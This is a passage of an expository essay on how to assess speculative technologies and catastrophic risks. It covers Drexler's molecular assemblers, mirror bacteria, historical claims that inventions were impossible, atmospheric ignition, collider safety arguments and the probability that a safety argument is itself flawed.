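A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a single device working at a million operations a second would take about 1.6 trillion years to assemble a kilogram. To finish in three hours, a factory would need about 5 million billion devices. People could make that many only if the devices helped to make more devices. Drexler also calculated that his factories could double their own capacity in less than 10,000 seconds, and at that rate one device could become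 5 million billion in about six days. The same arithmetic made people worry about machines that would keep copying themselves without limit.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers could never work. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) describes his two objections. Smalley thought that controlling a chemical reaction would mean controlling about ten atoms at once, and that the "fat fingers" needed to hold them would not fit into so small a space. He also thought the fingers would be sticky, because an atom would bond to whatever was holding it and not come off.

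Drexler replied that his designs did not need so many fingers. A machine could bring a reactive molecule up to a surface and let ordinary chemical forces complete the reaction, so it would have to control only a few atoms. As for stickiness, experimenters had already moved single atoms and put them down where they wanted. If these replies are right, Smalley's objections ruled out a machine that Drexler was not proposing, at least in *Nanosystems*. But the replies do not show that the proposed machine would work, since a reaction may be possible in principle and still fail too often for a factory to rely on it.

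In *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley argued instead that precise chemistry would need something like an enzyme, a protein that speeds up reactions in living cells. Enzymes work in water, he said, so they could never make most of the materials Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. This disproves the claim that enzymes need to be surrounded by water, but it does not show that a machine can assemble diamond in a vacuum.

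Drexler also objected that people were rejecting his calculations because the results would be so enormous. He compared these critics to someone in 1940 who rejected measurements of uranium fission because they did not believe an explosive could be a million times more powerful (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004). The comparison is fair as a warning, because the size of the consequences is a reason to check a calculation carefully but has no bearing on whether the atoms will behave as the calculation assumes. But Drexler had less evidence than the uranium physicists, who had measured fission in a laboratory.

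### The National Academies' four pages

Few institutions have examined the proposal closely. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reported seeing no evidence in peer-reviewed journals that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that investigated the subject, noted that the Royal Society seemed to be discussing the assemblers Drexler described in 1986 more than the factories he had described since.

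The US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the idea, and they gave it four pages of a 2006 report. They did not identify specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but they said nobody could reliably predict which reactions such factories could carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient the factories would be. They also found the work hard to evaluate because it fitted neither normal science nor normal engineering, and they recommended funding experiments linked to Drexler's models.

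Drexler, writing for the Oxford Martin School, called the National Academies' assessment favourable, while Open Philanthropy called it inconclusive. Open Philanthropy's reading seems more accurate. Drexler claimed a reliable lower bound on performance, and the National Academies thought nobody could yet give one. Their failure to find errors is only weak evidence in his favour, because their discussion was four pages long. It is also hard to say they refuted him, since they gave no reason why the machines could not work.

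### Possible, but in how many centuries?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disagrees with him about the future. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and that physical law allows factories far better than today's. But the calculations are little help in predicting how soon anyone will build them, because they would be just as correct if technology kept improving at its present pace for several centuries, or ten times more slowly for thousands of years.

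Hanson objects in particular to Drexler's expectation that the change will come suddenly. A mature factory could work quickly, but it doesn't follow that people will develop one quickly. Industry can now build jets that circle the world fast, he argues, but this hardly implied that the first country with any industry could take over the world. Hanson guessed in 2013 that engineers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years, and that one to three centuries remained. If that pace held, the rest would take about 60 to 240 years. Both estimates are guesses, because nobody knows how to measure percentage progress towards a machine that does not exist.

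Drexler and his collaborator Chris Phoenix were more optimistic, telling Open Philanthropy that a powerful version might be possible within a decade if people invested heavily and agreed on how to proceed. The three other specialists interviewed expected it to take longer. All of them thought that someone who watched the field closely would very likely see the technology coming, unless a government developed it in secret.

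How long a technology takes to develop may also depend on who does the work. Epoch AI complains that people who expect AI to produce molecular factories within a year or two have thought much harder about how capable AI will be than about how difficult the factories are to develop. It recommends choosing a specific technology, specifying the number and abilities of the AI systems, and then estimating how long they would need. This would turn a claim about physical possibility into one about feasibility, since it names both the means and the time. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that abundant robot labour might double in size within weeks.

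Chance and money also affect when a feasible technology gets built. Freitas and Merkle describe three researchers at the US National Bureau of Standards who came close to building a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can detect single atoms, in 1971. They lost their funding the next year. Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer invented the microscope at IBM in 1981 and won a Nobel Prize for it. The physics was the same in both years, so an exploratory engineer could have shown in 1971 that the instrument was feasible, but could not have predicted that it would take another ten years.

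### What laboratories have demonstrated

Researchers have shown that instruments can position individual atoms. In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope to spell the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to 4 degrees above absolute zero. This did little to answer Smalley's objection about stickiness, because xenon hardly forms chemical bonds. A Japanese experiment reported in 2003 is better evidence, because silicon atoms bond strongly. It used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put others back, at about −195 °C, so stickiness does not make it impossible to pick up and place atoms.

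But these experiments moved only a few atoms on flat surfaces, with large, slow instruments that are very far from a million operations a second. A 2008 theoretical study proposed a set of tools for building diamond atom by atom, but Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler and plans his own experiments, reports that no published experiment had directly followed it up by 2024. Nobody had used such tools to build a motor, let alone an assembler, which needs about 4 million atoms in the *Nanosystems* design. Rintamaki found that Drexler's mathematics worked well enough to be interesting, though perhaps not at the speeds and strengths in the book.

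Other researchers work with the soft molecules found in living things, folding DNA into chosen shapes and designing proteins that do not exist in nature. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, Drexler (2024) argues that deep learning has made protein engineering a practical way to begin. The physicist Richard Jones partly agrees. In Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, he says that machines the size of single molecules are certainly possible, since cells are full of them, but he doubts that people can use soft machines to build the hard ones Drexler describes. Cells therefore give Drexler much the same kind of evidence that vultures gave Mouillard. They prove that nature allows molecular machines, but not that the machines can be dry, rigid and made of diamond.

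### Deutsch's claim about knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch would say that anything Drexler has shown to be physically possible is also achievable. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can bring about anything the laws of nature do not forbid, given the right knowledge. Suppose that some transformation broke no law, yet nobody could ever achieve it, whatever they knew. This limit would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch thinks that every such regularity has an explanation, which is either a law of nature or follows from one, so the laws would forbid the transformation after all.

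This is a useful challenge to anyone who says a technology will *never* work. If Deutsch is right, they ought to be able to name the law of nature that forbids it, or at least expect that one exists. Pointing out that the task is very hard, or that everyone has failed so far, does not meet the challenge.

A critic can reply that the argument is nearly true by definition. Whenever something turns out to be unachievable, Deutsch can say that a law must have forbidden it, perhaps one we have not discovered. We could not then tell from the laws we know which technologies are achievable, which is what someone assessing a speculative technology wants to find out. Deutsch could answer that any scientific claim has this problem, since the laws we know may be wrong. But he would then be conceding that his principle cannot replace a detailed design.

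A more practical objection is that people may be unable to get the right knowledge in time. No law of physics stops a person from opening a lock with 10³⁰ possible combinations, and someone who knew the right one could do it in a minute. But a machine that tried a billion combinations a second could take 30 trillion years to find it. Deutsch's claim also leaves out money, materials and deadlines, so it cannot settle whether a technology is feasible in the sense an engineer or a government would mean. Nordmann's complaint that promoters of nanotechnology assume engineers can build whatever physics permits therefore still applies to promises with a deadline.

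### Mirror bacteria

Biologists recently had to judge whether mirror bacteria could exist and whether they would be dangerous, before anyone had made one. Many biological molecules, like hands, have a mirror image that they cannot be rotated into. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

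In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that mirror bacteria were probably at least ten years away and would need large investments and major technical advances. They warned that such bacteria could cause an unprecedented catastrophe, and recommended that nobody create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. Some of the scientists had hoped to help make a mirror cell, and the group said it had at first doubted that there was a serious risk.

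The argument that mirror bacteria are physically possible is unusually strong. The forces that govern chemistry act the same way on a molecule and its mirror image, apart from a difference far too small to matter to a cell. Ordinary bacteria live in ordinary surroundings, so we can conclude, without having to design one, that a mirror bacterium could live in mirror-image surroundings. The scientists had to extrapolate from the current state of biology to judge whether people could make one.

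Symmetry cannot show that a mirror bacterium would be dangerous, because the rest of the world would not be reversed too. The bacterium might starve, since much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. But according to the technical report, some nutrients have no handedness, so the bacterium might find enough to grow. The viruses that kill bacteria and many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants depend on molecules that fit together, so they might not work against it. If those defences failed to recognise the bacterium, it might cause lethal infections in many species and spread with little to stop it.

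Each of these steps is plausible, and experiments with mirror-image molecules support some of them. But nobody has seen how an immune system responds to a whole mirror bacterium, and making one to find out would be risky. The argument also treats uncertainty differently from exploratory engineering, in which Drexler assumes that uncertain parts perform badly and checks whether the machine still works. Someone guarding against an infection has to consider that the bacterium may perform well. This caution is sensible, but it identifies a danger that nobody has ruled out and does not establish a lower bound on the harm.

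Critics have mostly objected to acting so early. The biochemist Andrew Ellington compared it to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism was still very distant and that fear of one should not hold up work on the molecules. Such molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues also wanted that work to continue, so the two sides mainly disagree about how close research should be allowed to come to a living cell.

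How much we lose through caution depends on whether we give up only mirror bacteria or mirror molecules too. Giving up only the bacteria would sacrifice little if the molecules alone can provide most of the medical benefits, as Adamala and her colleagues believe. That choice would then resemble Hansson's example of the visitor who puts down a pistol that is probably not loaded. Giving up the molecules as well would mean losing possible treatments because of an organism that may never exist.

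Scientists at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed where research on mirror life should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists included mirror life in its annual Doomsday Clock statement, and noted that the international community had not yet agreed on a plan for dealing with it.

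## How far to trust an argument that something cannot happen

Experts who call a machine impossible have to rule out every design, but they often rule out only the one they have in mind. Scientists face the same difficulty when they argue that an experiment cannot cause a catastrophe, and a mistake there could do far more harm than damaging their reputations.

### Newcomb's square and cube

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901) that the answer depended on scientific discoveries nobody had yet made. Futility Closet's *Down to Earth* (2009) reprints his forecast that a watchmaker would build the first successful flyer, and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

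He explained why in a magazine article of 22 October 1903, which a newspaper summarised as *The Prospects for Flying*. Doubling every dimension of a small flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. On this argument, a model might fly while a copy large enough to carry a person would not.

The scaling law is correct, but it holds only if the inventor keeps the same design. Lift also grows with the square of the speed, so a machine that flies 1.4 times as fast can carry twice the weight on each square metre. An inventor can make a large machine lighter for its size than a small one. The Wright brothers, who flew eight weeks after Newcomb's article appeared, stretched cloth over a thin wooden frame. Their aeroplane, with its pilot, weighed about 7 kg for each square metre of wing, roughly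 the same loading as a large vulture's.

In the same article, Newcomb thought it quite likely that the 20th century would discover natural forces that let people fly between continents, according to a line quoted by Today in Science History. He denied only that anyone could do it with known materials, machines and forces, and he was wrong about that.

### Clarke's two failures

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected verdicts like Newcomb's in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) and sorted them into two kinds. One is a *failure of nerve*, which happens when someone has all the relevant facts and cannot accept what they imply. Newcomb is one of Clarke's main examples, because others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. Clarke discusses this kind of failure in a chapter reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017).

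Some of these critics did careful calculations. In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell worked out that a rocket would need a take-off weight of a million tons to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the true figure for the rockets of his own day at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he had assumed a wasteful route and such a gentle acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel fighting gravity near the ground.

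In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years, and added, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking." The Soviet Union first flew such a rocket over its full range in August 1957, nearly twelve years later, so his forecast was arguably right. His advice was still poor, because a country that wants a weapon in twelve years, or a defence against one, has to start thinking about it long before then. According to Clarke, the United States largely neglected long-range rockets for almost five years.

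Clarke calls the other kind a *failure of imagination*, in a chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints. Here people reason correctly from the facts they have but do not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of. Within a few decades astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours.

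### Rutherford and Szilard

Clarke's other example is Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were moonshine. Reports of what he said differ. In *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a short item in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, he says experiments had proved these hopes to be moonshine. In another version, he says only that nobody could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which was true.

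The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford's remark. He was discussing experiments in which a new accelerator fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the machine used much more energy than it produced. The blog also mentions the historian John Jenkin, who has questioned whether the remark expressed what Rutherford thought.

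The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, which annoyed him. According to MiGFlug's *Moonshine*, a popular account, he was crossing a London street when he realised that some element might release two neutrons whenever one struck it. Those two could release four, and so on. About 80 doublings would be enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. The reaction would supply its own neutrons, so nobody would have to aim a beam at each nucleus.

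Rutherford's reason for doubt applied to beams of particles, which Szilard's idea of a chain reaction did not need. But Szilard had not shown that a chain reaction was feasible, since he knew of no element that could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and a team in Chicago started the first chain reaction four years later. In 1933, then, physicists could say that one method would not work, but they did not know whether any other would.

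### What lists of mistakes leave out

Clarke concluded from his examples that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. His examples cannot support this law, because he chose cases in which the scientists were wrong. Suppose eminent scientists have called 1,000 inventions impossible and 20 of those inventions later worked. A writer could fill a chapter with those 20 cases, even though the scientists were right 98 per cent of the time.

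Few people remember correct judgements that something is impossible, because they make dull stories. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines. No such machine has ever worked, and the policy saved the Academy's members a lot of time.

Confident promises have failed as well. In about 1970, Clarke said in a talk on life in 2001 that ultra-intelligent machines would probably arrive by that year. He expected kitchens that reconstituted a month's supply of dried food at the turn of a dial, and thought that breeders could produce a clever animal servant, perhaps from chimpanzees, within a few decades. He correctly predicted a home console with a screen and keyboard that would show newspapers from all over the world, though he expected it within ten years. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control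 fusion energy within two decades, but power stations still do not run on it.

Past mistakes by other experts are weak evidence against a new verdict of "impossible". How far to trust the verdict depends on the argument for it. The French Academy relied on long experience of machines of every kind, and physicists later explained its verdict with the law of conservation of energy, which applies to machines of any design. Newcomb and Campbell relied on assumptions about how a builder would approach the job, which a cleverer builder could avoid.

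### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could set off nuclear reactions in the atmosphere that would spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take that chance (quoted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

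Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who discusses the report on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, does not know whether physicists had used exactly the same reasoning before the test.

Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. The reaction would spread if that energy heated the surrounding air enough to make its nuclei fuse too. That depends on whether very hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. It loses energy mainly through the radiation its electrons give off when they swerve past nuclei. Most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

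Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, that each reaction would release a lot of energy and that all of this energy would stay where it was produced. Even then, energy losses were greater than gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed uncomfortably as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains.

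No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be more than 50 metres in radius, or the fast particles from each reaction would escape with their energy. Heating that much air would take the energy from splitting roughly a thousand tonnes of uranium, while the first atomic bombs split about a kilogram each. In such a large region, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more of their energy, cooling the air further.

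Konopinski and his colleagues made a much better argument than Newcomb, who assumed that the builder would make no improvements. They gave uncertain quantities the values that most favoured a disaster. But their report covers only the ways of burning they had thought of. They admitted that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going, and they called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

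Later work strengthened their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated what a planet would need in order to burn, and found that neither the Earth's air nor its oceans could burn. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite them. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of about 50 megatons.

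*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) describes an interview, published in 1959, in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could derive such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large. The report argued that the losses always exceed the gains, which would make the risk zero, but it gives no indication of how large the risk is if that argument is wrong.

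### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

The official history of the bomb project added that matter throughout the visible universe seems to be stable, which was another reason for confidence. Physicists later developed this idea into the main argument that particle colliders are safe.

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Some people had feared that it would make *strangelets*, small lumps of strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that contains a third kind of quark as well as the two found in ordinary nuclei. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if strange matter is stable, lumps of it can have a negative charge, and a collider can make such lumps. The strangelet would also have to survive long enough to come to rest, after which it might absorb one nucleus after another until it had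 converted the whole planet. Most physicists find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

To avoid relying on theory alone, two groups pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, sometimes with more energy than any collider can produce. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might pass straight through, whereas one made in a head-on collision at RHIC could be almost at rest. Arnon Dar and his colleagues therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would eventually slow down and end up inside new stars, which would explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often.

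These observations put an upper limit on the risk, and one can work out how strong the limit is. Suppose the Moon has had 100,000 times as many chances of disaster as RHIC would have in ten years, and p is the probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time. The probability that the Moon would have survived is then:

P(Moon survives) = e^(−100,000 × p)

If p were close to 1, the Moon would almost certainly not have survived, but if p were 1 in 100,000, it would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a large risk but almost no evidence against a risk of 1 in 100,000. On their most cautious assumptions, Wit Busza and his colleagues obtained a limit of roughly 1 in 100,000 from the Moon's survival.

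Kent's main complaint was that physicists presented such limits as reassuring. Dar's group put the risk over ten years below 1 in 50 million. With 6 billion people alive, that limit allows an expected loss of:

6 billion × 1/50 million = 120 deaths

Kent doubts that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. In the first version of their report, Busza's group said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. Dar's group said their result showed that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, a catastrophe would be likely in that time.

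To find a stricter standard, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of a serious accident until it is below 1 in a million a year. Such an accident might kill about five people, so the expected loss is five deaths in a million years. To match that figure, the yearly risk of killing 6 billion people would have to be about 1 in a million billion. Critics object that he counts the harms of an experiment but not its benefits, and he concedes that this is partly fair. He replies that benefits might justify a risk but cannot make it negligible, and the public had been told that the risk was negligible.

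He stressed that an upper limit is not an estimate. All the evidence was consistent with a risk of exactly zero, and he thought the risk was zero if current theory was correct. But the limits also depended on theory. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes one gap he found. If strangelets last for more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to reach a star.

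Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if most others had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that accelerators carried a risk of less than 1 in a trillion per year. This supported the original conclusion, but the original argument for it had contained an unnoticed flaw.

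### Adding the chance of a flaw

Critics of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which opened near Geneva in 2008, worried more about black holes. Physicists never published a probability for a black hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody could object to a risk that small, but the chance of a mistake in the calculation is much larger.

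Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take this into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it is flawed, so the catastrophe can happen in one of two ways, with A true or with A false. Adding their probabilities gives:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Each term can be written as a product, as with the accident that might cause a famine:

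P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X given A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

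The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the reported risk were 1 in 10⁴⁰ instead of one in a billion, or even zero because the event was judged impossible, the total would still be about one in a million. Once the reported risk is much smaller than the second term, reducing it further barely changes the total.

For ordinary risks the correction hardly matters. Adding one in a million to a 10 per cent chance of a house fire barely changes the estimate. But if a catastrophe that would kill 6.5 billion people is estimated to have a one-in-a-billion chance, the same addition raises the expected loss from 6.5 deaths to about 6,500.

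Mistakes in published science are common enough to make a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw plausible. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even with lives at stake, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Longer arguments have more steps that could be wrong. The cosmic-ray argument by Dar's group had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than 100,000 times the risk the group reported.

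An argument can be wrong in its calculation, in its model of the particular situation or in the general theory behind it. Lord Kelvin relied on a faulty theory when he estimated that the Earth, which is about 4.5 billion years old, was between 20 and 40 million years old. He based his estimate on how quickly a hot planet cools, and nobody then knew that radioactivity produces heat inside the Earth.

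### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would turn lithium-6 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they expected lithium-7 to do almost nothing. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 as well, which made more tritium and a far bigger explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

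Bravo's designers understood nuclear physics very well, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Overlooking a "less simple mode of burning" in the atmosphere would have been the same kind of mistake. Bravo shows that even the best-funded physicists, who had strong reasons to be careful, could miss something important.

Bravo does not show how often such errors happen, because people remember it, like the examples in Clarke's book, for having gone wrong. It also involved an explosion that everyone expected, and misjudging its size by a factor of two to four is very different from ruling out a catastrophe that then happens.

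### Where the second number comes from

The weak point of the formula is P(X given not A), the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it for the LHC. Most flaws would not matter, because an argument can contain a mistake and still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that RHIC was safe, but their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

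Whether a risk is acceptable can depend entirely on the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that people would accept an expected loss of 1,000 deaths for the sake of the LHC, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw. The probability of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent. They call it "overly bold" to assume this without a further argument. But someone could argue for it by estimating the odds of the conditions a disaster would require. If each of the first three conditions for a strangelet disaster had a 1 in 10 chance of holding, and the three were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. A physicist might well give much lower odds. Those would also be guesses, but about particular claims in physics, which other physicists can dispute.

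Doubt about an argument can raise a risk estimate of one in a billion far more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero. If the estimate were middling, doubt could just as well lower it as raise it.

More worryingly, the method could make any absurd danger look serious. Every argument might be flawed, including the argument that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that if nobody can describe a way for a dropped pencil to end the world, then *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils, but not when somebody has invented a mechanism, however implausible, that would make one choice more dangerous than the other.

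There is a better answer in the formula itself. Suppose a crank announces that whistling in a lift will blow up the Moon, and a reasonable person gives this a probability of 1 in a trillion. A physicist then publishes a refutation that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If we gave the disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance in that case, the total would jump to about one in a million, merely because somebody had bothered to reply. That makes no sense. If the total was 1 in a trillion to begin with, the risk given a flaw can be at most 1 in a billion, because:

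1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000,000

So the formula can't turn an absurd danger into a serious one unless someone enters an absurdly high number. Anyone using it first needs to consider how likely the catastrophe seemed before the safety argument existed. Exploding moons never seemed a real possibility, but atmospheric ignition seemed possible enough to worry some of the world's best physicists, so a flaw in the argument against it would have mattered.

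*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how to respond to public warnings of disaster, answers the complaint that the probabilities given in such warnings have no objective basis. It points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people have to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, they have to work with rough expert judgements. This is a good reason to make an estimate, though the estimate will still be rough.

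The formula applies to Ord and colleagues' own argument as well, as they point out. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that readers should simply believe the report's figure of one in a billion. The average of the two answers is:

(0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

Even a reader who strongly doubts the method should therefore put the risk at about a hundred times the report's estimate, if they accept the example's other numbers.

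### Arguments that can fail separately

A second safety argument can reduce the chance that every argument is flawed. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, the second term of the formula falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

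Few arguments are that independent. Suppose both rely on the same theory, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in a way that ruins them both. The chance that both fail is then slightly more than 1 in 10,000, and the second term is about 1 in 10 million. The second argument reduces the danger by a factor of ten, whereas a fully independent one would reduce it by a factor of a thousand. Kent warned of this problem in the case of RHIC. Physicists needed theory to interpret the evidence from cosmic rays, so one mistake could undermine both the theory and the evidence, which makes the combination less reassuring than it seems.

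Giddings and Mangano made a stronger case in 2008 that the LHC was safe, using three arguments. First, any black hole the machine made would evaporate almost at once, which follows from several different physical theories. Second, if black holes were stable, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years. Those with an electric charge would have stopped inside the planet, which has survived, so a black hole from the LHC could be dangerous only if it lost its charge. Third, physicists have no good reason to think that a black hole could lose its charge without evaporating.

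Finally, they supposed that black holes were both stable and uncharged. In some versions of the theory, such a black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach the end of its natural life first. In the versions where it would grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays would also have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even uncharged black holes. But astronomers can see white dwarfs far older than this would allow.

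For all three arguments to fail, physicists would have to be wrong about evaporation, about electric charge and about very dense stars. Some of the physics appears in more than one argument, so nobody can simply multiply the chances of error. But the three arguments together are much more convincing than a single calculation that produces an extremely small number.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team look for reasons to think an experiment is safe while another tries to show that it is dangerous, with each team continually correcting the other. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular machine, and to include experts who had no stake in running it. At Brookhaven, the laboratory that wanted to switch the collider on had chosen the physicists who reviewed its safety, and those physicists had judged for themselves how much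 risk was acceptable.

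## Which speculative scenarios deserve attention

Experts can spend months checking whether a single machine might destroy the Earth. Nobody can do this for every imagined disaster, so researchers and governments have to choose which scenarios to examine. Some philosophers think ethicists have given remote possibilities attention that present problems needed.

### Nordmann's case against speculative ethics

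When Nordmann published his critique in 2007, ethicists were debating whether nanotechnology would make people immortal or let machines read minds. He thought these debates tended to begin with an "if" and then treat it as fact. The minutes of a workshop on links between brains and computers show how this can happen. In 2002, completely paralysed patients could spell out words on a screen by concentrating, at a rate of 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could manage 40 bits, or about five letters. According to the minutes, similar progress might make these devices as fast as natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that nobody had shown that progress would continue at that rate. He also doubted that choosing letters by concentrating was a step towards transmitting thoughts, because it is unclear whether a thought exists in one person's brain in a form that a machine could read.

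The workshop's guess was too optimistic, but not absurdly so. In 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. But these implants detect a person's attempts to speak, so they don't read thoughts in the sense that worried the ethicists.

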